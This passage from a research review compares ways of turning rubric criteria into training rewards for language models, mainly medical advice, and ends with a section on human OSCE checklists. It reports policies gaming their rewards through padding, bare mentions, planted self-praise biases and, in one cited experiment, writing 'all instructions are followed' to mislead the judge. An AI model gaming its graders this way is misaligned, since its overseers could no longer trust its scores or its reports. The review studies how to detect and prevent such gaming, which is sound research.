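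The failure clauses can also be too strict. An answer that tells the user to go to hospital at once but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points. The researchers' automatic checks confirm that every criterion belongs to exactly one group, but not that the rewritten text makes medical sense.

### An edit test before training

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them to see what each reward would encourage. The table shows the change in reward on a 100-point scale. "Grouped" uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original criteria word for word and adds an instruction that all of them must hold.

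| Edit | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Adding up the criterion scores rewards a bare mention, and grouping the criteria removes nearly all of that reward. If the effects of the two edits add up, removing an answer's key advice and adding a bare mention would raise its total score by 6.4 points.

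However, no reward in the table falls much when the key advice is removed. Under ProRubric the loss is 2.2 points, which a single bare mention would recover. Perhaps the untrained answers had already failed most of the groups that contained the key advice, so there was little credit left to lose. The test is good evidence that a sum rewards bare mentions, but much weaker evidence that grouping protects the most important decision.

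### Training with the same criteria

The researchers then trained policies on the different rewards. Two of these rewards, the grouped version and implicit aggregation, keep every criterion word for word and change only how the judge's assessment becomes a score. Implicit aggregation gives one score for the whole rubric.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
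| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Training on the summed score lowered the model's appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of those points (32%), and implicit aggregation recovered 10.7 (38%). ProRubric did no better than implicit aggregation, even though it also rewrote the criteria. With the 8B model, grouping recovered 35% of the loss, ProRubric 49% and implicit aggregation 55%. Every trained version still scored well below the untrained model.

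These results show that the way verdicts are combined matters, but they don't show that criteria must hold jointly. ProRubric worked about as well when the judge could give a group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale, and implicit aggregation doesn't group criteria. The only thing the successful versions share is that the judge no longer gives each criterion a separate verdict for a formula to add up.

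That change also gives the judge a different task. A judge that forms one opinion about several requirements might mark down a bloated answer even though no criterion mentions bloat. In the grouped version, the judge also decides whether every requirement in the group is met, so the benefit could come from that stricter rule or from the broader judgment. A cleaner test would collect separate verdicts, as in the summed version, and have a program give credit only if every verdict in a group is positive.

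The training records are also inconclusive. If the stricter rule drives learning, the policy trained under that rule should be especially likely to complete groups that are missing only one criterion. Both that policy and the one trained on the sum showed this pattern.

### Evidence from other experiments

A separate experiment on following instructions also favours all-or-nothing credit, with some complications. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, and compared this with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The benchmark has three parts:

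| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward trained the model directly for the test. It still lost by eight points on instructions from earlier turns. On complex single requests, the share-based reward left the model almost eleven points worse than before training, a drop that is harder to explain by the choice of test alone.

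Qian and colleagues found little benefit from changing how scores are combined when they evaluated finished answers. Keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed, they averaged scores within branches of a tree of related criteria and then combined the branches. Accuracy on pairs of answers fell by 0.60 points with one judge and 1.67 with another. Their method is still a weighted average, though, so it doesn't test a rule that requires several criteria to be met together. Evaluation also doesn't involve training a policy that could learn to collect easy points, so a formula that works well in evaluation could still fail in training.

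### Length, weights, drift and training data

The policy trained on the sum wrote nearly four times as much as the untrained model, so length could explain its low appropriateness score. Halving the maximum length of an answer cut the average to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. The partial-credit version is even better evidence that length alone can't explain the difference between the rewards, because its answers were almost as long as the sum-trained policy's and scored 10 points higher. Neither comparison shows what would happen if the sum-trained policy wrote only 3,000 characters.

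Reweighting the criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and turned needless tests into penalties. If the original weights were equal and these categories didn't overlap, critical criteria would have gone from 13.5% of the positive points to about 38%. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original sum. Fan and colleagues treat weighting and aggregation as separate choices, and this test changed only the weights, so an answer could still make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting a few easy ones.

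The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the original model. Each cell below shows appropriateness, then coverage.

| Strength of penalty | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 / 32.1 | 36.8 / 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 / 28.8 | 36.9 / 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 / 27.7 | 48.0 / 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 / 28.4 | 53.6 / 28.4 |

When the scores were summed, only the strongest penalty restored much appropriateness, and it kept just 1.8 of the 5.5 points gained in coverage. The researchers conclude that this penalty works by stopping the policy from learning. Combining ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01 looks more useful, since it gained 3.9 points of coverage over the untrained model and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. Before the runs, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 10 points at a penalty strength of 0.005 and at least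 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

The last control used no reward. Instead, a model was trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six attempts. It reached 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. The researchers take this as evidence that the data does harm only when used as an additive reward. But picking the best of six answers optimises the score far less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, so the criteria could still be flawed in ways that do harm only under heavier optimisation. The result also depends on who wrote the examples.

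Imitation also beat ProRubric on appropriateness by almost 30 points and matched it on coverage. But it lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. A developer who cares mainly about written medical advice should therefore try training on good example answers before designing a better reward.

### Different judges, different losses

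The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. The table gives appropriateness scores from three of them.

| Judge | Untrained | Sum | Grouped | Implicit aggregation | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |

With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the three alternatives recovered 31% to 41% of the loss, close to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate, but plain grouping did better than ProRubric. With Doubao-lite as the judge, the loss was only 8.2 points and implicit aggregation recovered nearly all of it. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training judge, so it may share the mistakes that the policy learned to exploit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna are probably more reliable here.

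DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The safest conclusion from these figures is that adding up the criteria did harm and each alternative reduced it, since this held with all three judges.

### Science, dialogue and writing

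The researchers repeated the comparison in three other subjects. In these tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded answers on four general criteria: whether they address the main request first, suit the user's situation, avoid unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table also shows how much two edits to the untrained model's answers changed the summed score.

| Subject | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric | Pay for a bare mention | Pay for unrequested substance |
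|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both edits earn the most points in medicine, where answers also declined the most, as the incentive argument predicts. The other three subjects don't fit that argument. Of these, unrequested substance earned the most points in writing, where answers improved, and the fewest in science, where they declined the most. The researchers don't explain why the writing answers improved. Readers may welcome more detail in a story or an essay, in which case the extra material is worth the points it earns.

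In dialogue, implicit aggregation and grouping the original criteria each recovered most of the loss, a larger share than in medicine. In science, neither method recovered more than 3.2 points, and neither did rewriting each criterion separately without grouping. ProRubric, which groups and rewrites, recovered 7.5 points. The science rubrics average about 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects, and often ask for a specific derivation that a bare mention can't satisfy. Because ProRubric's rewriting adds failure clauses, its success in science supports improving the criteria as much as changing how they are combined.

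It isn't clear that the science answers got worse, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always chose them over the untrained model's when it had no rubric. Yet at most 1% of the answers it chose passed its own check for unhelpful or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the clutter, as a student revising for an exam might.

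The sum also did better where completeness was the goal. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the 4B policy trained on the sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric's.

### Adding a missing criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that include too little about what to avoid. They found a milder imbalance in HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight goes to content and 22.5% to avoiding faults. They suggested adding targeted negative criteria but did not test this.

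*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment close to that test. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave this criterion the average weight of a ProRubric group, which for the car accident question would be about 58 points, or a fifth of the new total.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
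|---|---|---|
| Sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

With scores still summed, the new criterion recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as grouping the original criteria did, and coverage didn't fall. The gains from the two kinds of change are nearly additive. By the formula in the first section, the interaction between the new criterion and implicit aggregation is 44.1 − 34.2 − 36.7 + 26.0 = −0.8. Fixing the criteria and changing how they combine therefore seem to address largely separate problems. Together they recovered 64% of the loss and left the model 10 points below where it started.

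The researchers don't count the new criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria in the test. This overlap is a fair reason to distrust the size of the gain, but it also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view, since a rubric that omits what physicians care about is incomplete.

The judge applied the new criterion poorly. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of the failures sampled as unwarranted. Removing an answer's key sentence raised the failure rate only to 57.1%, while adding terms from the rubric raised it to 81.7%. The criterion seems to have worked mainly by discouraging padding. It might help more with a judge that could detect a missing decision.

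*AdvancedIF* also describes a repair made by adding criteria. In early experiments, the policy learned to mislead the judge by writing lines such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria, one against artefacts such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but give examples and no measurements. Because their reward was all-or-nothing, an answer that failed either new criterion earned no reward, so the repair depended on both the criteria and the rule for combining them.

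### Adjusting HealthBench for length

OpenAI has kept HealthBench's additive scoring and now corrects the final score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a developer could raise a score without making the answers more useful. To estimate the effect, the company ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity and fitted a straight line. The formula is:

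adjusted score = score − k × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is measured in characters, and k is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Of the five models in that card, GPT-5.1 had the highest HealthBench score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9), because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same values of k.

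By a rough calculation, the adjustment would lower the untrained model's coverage in the ProRubric experiment from 26.6 to about 21, and the sum-trained policy's from 32.1 to about −26. The adjusted score would therefore show that something had gone wrong, although the experiment's answers are far longer than those of the models OpenAI lists, and a different judge graded them.

But the adjustment would also rank the policy with the halved length limit (about 2) above ProRubric (about −12), although ProRubric's answers scored almost 10 points higher for appropriateness. It deducts the same amount for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters the user needed. Like the sum it corrects, it can't take account of what the rest of the answer contains.

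## Can training resist gaming while criteria are still scored one by one?

Several recent methods still score each criterion separately and add up the scores, but try to make the total harder to exploit. One changes which criteria count at each training step. Others look for faults in the rubric and fix them before or during training.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues leave the criteria as written but score the policy on a random selection of them. At each step, the method drops a fixed fraction of a rubric's criteria, such as half, but always keeps at least three, and computes the usual weighted sum from those that remain. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same selection, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

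The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions outside the training data, using HealthBench's hard subset for medicine and 368 ResearchQA questions for science. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers against the full rubrics. The researchers did not use the stronger judge for the reward because it costs 20 times as much.

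With ordinary training, the 8B medical policy's score from the stronger judge rose to 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
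|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In every row of the table, dropout matched or beat ordinary training. But another 8B medical run, which dropped 60% of the criteria, scored 27.7, slightly below the 28.2 without dropout. The medical gains are no larger than the variation between runs. Two runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. Nearly every other setting had only one run. The science gains are mostly larger and therefore more convincing.

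Dropout also only slowed the decline. With dropout, the 8B science policies still lost 16.4 and 18.0 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were similar either way, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. In medicine, the ordinary 8B policy's peak (31.2) was higher than the late average with dropout (30.1). The self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues developed might identify the right stopping point without an expensive judge.

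### What random omission does on average

Suppose the method drops each criterion with probability f. An answer's lead over its group is the sum of wδ over all the criteria, where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. Yang and colleagues show that, across random selections:

average lead = (1 − f) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (w₁²δ₁² + … + wₘ²δₘ²)

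Dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, so it doesn't change which answers are ahead on average. It does add noise, and it adds more when a lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If f is one half, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

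Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works because a shortcut, such as a fixed template that satisfies "well organised", earns credit only when its criterion counts, so training never reinforces it reliably. But dropout removes the same share of credit from a correct diagnosis as from a template. Each question also gets its own random selection of criteria. If "well organised" appears in 100 of the rubrics in a training step, it still counts in about 50 of them, give or take 5, so the template earns credit at every step. A criterion that belongs to only one question either counts or doesn't. By this reasoning, the noise should hinder question-specific criteria most, yet the dropout policies improved most on those criteria.

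GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation. The formulas above describe the lead before that step, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In a group of two answers, the division gives +1 to the higher-scoring answer and −1 to the other, however small the gap. Suppose answer A wins a 3-point criterion with a template, and answer B wins a 1-point criterion with better content. On the full rubric, A always gets +1. If dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, A gets +1 in half the steps, −1 in a quarter and 0 in a quarter, for an average of 0.25. If A had won both criteria, its average would be 0.75. Dropout therefore reinforces A three times as strongly on average when it wins both criteria, whereas training on the full rubric reinforces it equally in both cases.

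On this account, dropout helps by favouring answers that do better across the rubric, and the noise is a side effect. An experiment could check this by averaging the standardised results over many random selections at each step, which would still favour those answers but remove most of the noise. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test, and they call their own explanation a motivating intuition.

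However dropout works, it doesn't solve the problems caused by prerequisites and joint requirements, because the score is still a sum. In some training steps, the dose criterion counts but the diagnosis criterion doesn't, so a correct diagnosis earns nothing.

Of the ways criteria interact, dropout comes closest to addressing overlap. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only an eighth of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point lead, for the 4B medical policy, comes from comparing the second run of each method. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. Block dropout also doesn't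 correct the weights, so on average the repeated requirement still counts three times.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. A separate team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such gaps before training begins. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model has written from the question alone. It then repeats these steps:

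1. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task.
2. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that never sees the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model changes the rubric. The method accepts the change only if the answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria survive.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the continent.

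The researchers tested the rubrics by measuring how often the better of two answers got the higher score. Accuracy averaged 77.1% over nine test sets after repair, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. It fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out faulty answers. Repair added few criteria, raising the average on JudgeBench from 4.4 to 4.7.

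The repaired rubrics also gave the best results on 13 of 15 measures when the researchers used them to train three small policies. But each policy trained for only about 47 steps (three passes over 2,000 questions, with 128 questions per step), and quality in the medical dropout experiment didn't begin to fall until around step 240. The result therefore doesn't show that repaired rubrics would withstand longer training.

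RubricArmor can reduce overlap, because the repair model has to write criteria that check distinct requirements. It does little about compensation, because a repair succeeds if the faulty answer loses a single criterion. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer with a serious fault can still score 0.8 and beat a safe answer that misses two minor points. The attacker also looks only for answers with full marks, though a policy can exploit a rubric without earning full marks. Each criterion must check one requirement that an answer can fail independently of the others, so the method would tend to put a drug and its dose in separate criteria.

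*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also revises rubrics before training. It compares versions of a rubric on artificial pairs of answers and discourages unnecessary criteria, which could reduce overlap between criteria too.

### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only once a policy starts to change, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria at every training step. A language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into about eight new weighted criteria. The score is then the sum over the original and new criteria.

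The researchers illustrate the method with a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. The researchers want a new criterion to reward the first addition. But comparing two answers can reveal a difference without showing which is right. Here the new criterion would reward a false statement, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

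With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the added criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. Some of the added criteria do discourage padding, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration". Mahmoud and colleagues found too few criteria of this kind in their rubrics.

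Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the training signal is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is itself a weighted sum. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a criterion can describe a combination. The physician's ratings in the first section fit a sum exactly if the rubric has a criterion for getting both things right:

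quality = 20 + 40 × (right diagnosis) − 5 × (dosage detail) + 35 × (both)

So adding criteria could in principle capture any interaction between pass-or-fail criteria. But the method removes new criteria that overlap substantially, and a criterion that requires meeting two others overlaps with both by design. RubricArmor's rules would also exclude such a criterion.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to train an 8B model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the model's answers and proposes new criteria, including penalties for gaming such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores. In a demonstration with one question, the model sometimes put Python code in a survey paper. After a penalty for this was added, the code became less common. Without the added criteria, the average score on three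 benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

The instructions for writing these criteria forbid including both a reward and a penalty for the same behaviour, which avoids the most common overlap in HealthBench's rubrics, but they don't cover prerequisites.

To keep the list short, DR Tulu keeps the added criteria on which the answers' scores vary most. But once no answer contains code, scores on the penalty for code stop varying, so the method deletes that penalty and the fault could return. In the dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 with no defence. They suspect that such criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to game.

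### Rewriting criteria between stages

Unclear wording can also cause undeserved credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers from training and deleted everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

The method trains in stages and revises the rubric between them. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the verdicts agree better with a panel's verdicts and if a reviewer finds that the original requirement hasn't changed. It also shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, while keeping essential criteria weighted above optional ones.

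MetaRubric adjusts the sum of its criterion scores in two ways. It caps the total using a separate score for how well the evidence supports the whole answer. It then multiplies the result by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If Q is 0.4, the answer loses 30% of its reward. Padding can therefore reduce the reward for everything else in the answer, just as it makes the rest less useful to a reader. The multiplier addresses this one interaction, but no experiment tested the method without it, so its contribution is unknown. Because it applies to the whole answer, it also can't make credit for a dose depend on whether the diagnosis is right.

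On the accuracy criteria in HealthBench's hard subset, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 with MetaRubric and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Another training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric's changes. Each result comes from one run. When the researchers trained a fresh policy on the final rubric, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They infer from this that the rubric has to change as the policy's errors change. If so, a developer can't reuse the finished rubric for another model.

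*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses rewards to decide when to revise the rubrics. When the policy's answers persistently earn nearly identical rewards, it switches from training the policy to training the model that writes the rubrics. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

### Planting a bias to see when gaming starts

A developer who adds penalties during training needs to know when gaming begins, which is hard to establish in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment in which they planted a known fault. One judge gives an ordinary rubric score, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a single feature, such as self-praise. They count gaming as having begun once the bonus has raised the reward clearly above the ordinary score and the feature has become common in high-scoring answers.

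They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four planted biases on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in successful answers. The last column gives the policy's score on a related benchmark, with the score after training without a planted bias in brackets.

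| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Gaming begins | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
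| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias toward a feature later if that feature rarely appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning strengthens features that appear in successful answers, while the policy has to find other features by chance. Self-praise came last on both datasets and did the most damage, so a short trial run could miss the worst problem.

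How fast a policy exploits a bias after discovering it seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature the bias rewards. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format in 66% of trials and the other features in at least 95%. The format was also the only feature that did not spread quickly once gaming had begun.

The researchers then built an agent to find where gaming began from training logs. It could read the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, then narrowed the range. It detected gaming in all six runs and located the start with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents also detected all six but were less precise, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time missed three. The comparison included only runs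 with gaming, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

CHERRL's planted biases resemble contamination inside the judge. They don't imitate prerequisites or joint requirements, because the bonus they add is the same whatever else the answer contains. The bonus also lies outside the rubric, so dropping criteria would not remove it. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this kind of gaming by checking criteria with a program where possible and, for each remaining criterion, showing the judge only the material it needs. Hiding the rest of the answer prevents the judge from rewarding self-praise there, but also from detecting that a correct dose belongs to the wrong diagnosis.

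## What happened when human examiners scored by checklist?

Many medical schools use an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and do a short task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. Medical educators have long argued about whether examiners should mark a checklist of specific actions or use a global rating scale, which asks for broader judgments of how well the candidate performed.

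### Checklists and global ratings

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global rating scales on 53 surgical residents with one to six years of specialist training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, where two surgeons marked them. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

The researchers measured how consistent each resident's results were from station to station, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Checklist scores reached 0.79. Global ratings reached 0.85 on their own and 0.89 when the surgeon had completed a checklist first. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, a checklist examination would need about 12 stations to reach 0.85 and about 17 to reach 0.89.

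Global ratings also predicted residents' level of training better than checklist scores did. Surgeons who recognised the senior residents might have rated them more generously, but that would not easily explain why the pattern was very similar when the researchers used both scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations.

Pooled results from 45 studies that used both methods in simulated clinical work are more favourable to checklists:

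| Consistency | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Between items | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well under both methods. Scores were much more consistent across items under global ratings, but this is weak evidence in their favor, because the checklist figure comes from only four studies and a halo effect would also make scores consistent across items. More importantly, consistency across items can be measured for global ratings only because these scales often have several items of their own. Many of these studies therefore compared broad criteria with narrow ones and did not test whether examiners should add up marks at all.

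Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.76. Dividing by √(0.78 × 0.81) corrects for disagreement between examiners and gives about 0.96, so the methods may measure nearly the same thing. This estimate is rough, and it is too high if the same examiner filled in both forms and made the same mistakes on each.

A checklist doesn't guarantee objectivity. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters used a checklist to mark videos of 22 residents, and their agreement was only 0.30 on whether actions were correct and 0.39 on whether they were timely. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, which covered simulated emergencies with children, agreement was above 0.9 for both the checklist and the global ratings. That paper stresses careful design, testing and rater training.

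### Do checklists penalise experts?

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) raised a more serious objection in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease early and skip questions that no longer matter. A checklist with a point for every question could then score the doctor below a thorough student. The criteria interact because the value of asking one question depends on what the doctor has learned from the others.

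The same group later looked for ways to measure expertise directly. To find out how experts' interviews differ from novices', Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians interviewing actors (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002).

Checklist scores do rise with skill in some groups. Examiners used both checklists and global ratings to score internal medicine residents in their first four years of training, at 27 stations over three sittings. At 13 stations, scores rose equally with training under both methods. Global ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station. Perhaps doctors start to take shortcuts later in their careers, in which case a checklist could work well for residents but badly for their teachers.

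Scores also depend on which items the checklist includes. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations in which items that help to distinguish between competing diagnoses gave more generalisable scores than lists of everything a candidate might do. A thoroughness checklist resembles the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues criticised, where over 90% of the weight rewarded including something. An efficient expert would lose many fewer points if the checklist dropped routine items.

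Homer, Fuller and colleagues write in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* that examiners have moved from yes-or-no items towards key features and larger "chunked" items that can have different weights, but that the debate over checklists doesn't always reflect this. Some of the older evidence against checklists may not apply to current ones.

### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that many pieces of university work would get different grades if examiners graded them by separate criteria rather than as a whole, even if the examiners made no errors. His argument covers work with no single correct answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

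One reason is that any list leaves out some criteria. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12, but Sadler once collected more than 50. Sometimes an essay's quality depends on a criterion that isn't on the list. The examiner must then either ignore it or break an implicit promise to students that only the announced criteria count.

Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is complete. The list passes only if nobody can find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. RubricArmor, described in the previous section, automates much of the second half of this test by having a model write bad answers that get full marks.

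Criteria that seem distinct when written down can also overlap when examiners apply them. Sadler observes that the first few may cover nearly everything notable about a work, leaving little for the rest.

Sadler also objects to adding up the marks. He argues that good presentation should earn nothing if an essay barely addresses the question, but a sum gives credit for it anyway. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and he doubts that a more elaborate formula could account for them. This seems too pessimistic, because a rubric writer can specify just the few interactions that matter. A rule that presentation counts only if the essay answers the question would solve the problem in his example.

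Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it can't show how common these problems are. He reports that examiners often form an overall view while reading, and if the total doesn't match that view, many adjust the separate marks until it does. A flawed rubric can then produce sensible grades because examiners correct its results. An AI judge that scores each criterion in a separate call never sees the total, so it can't make this correction, and a rubric that worked well for human examiners may work less well for it.

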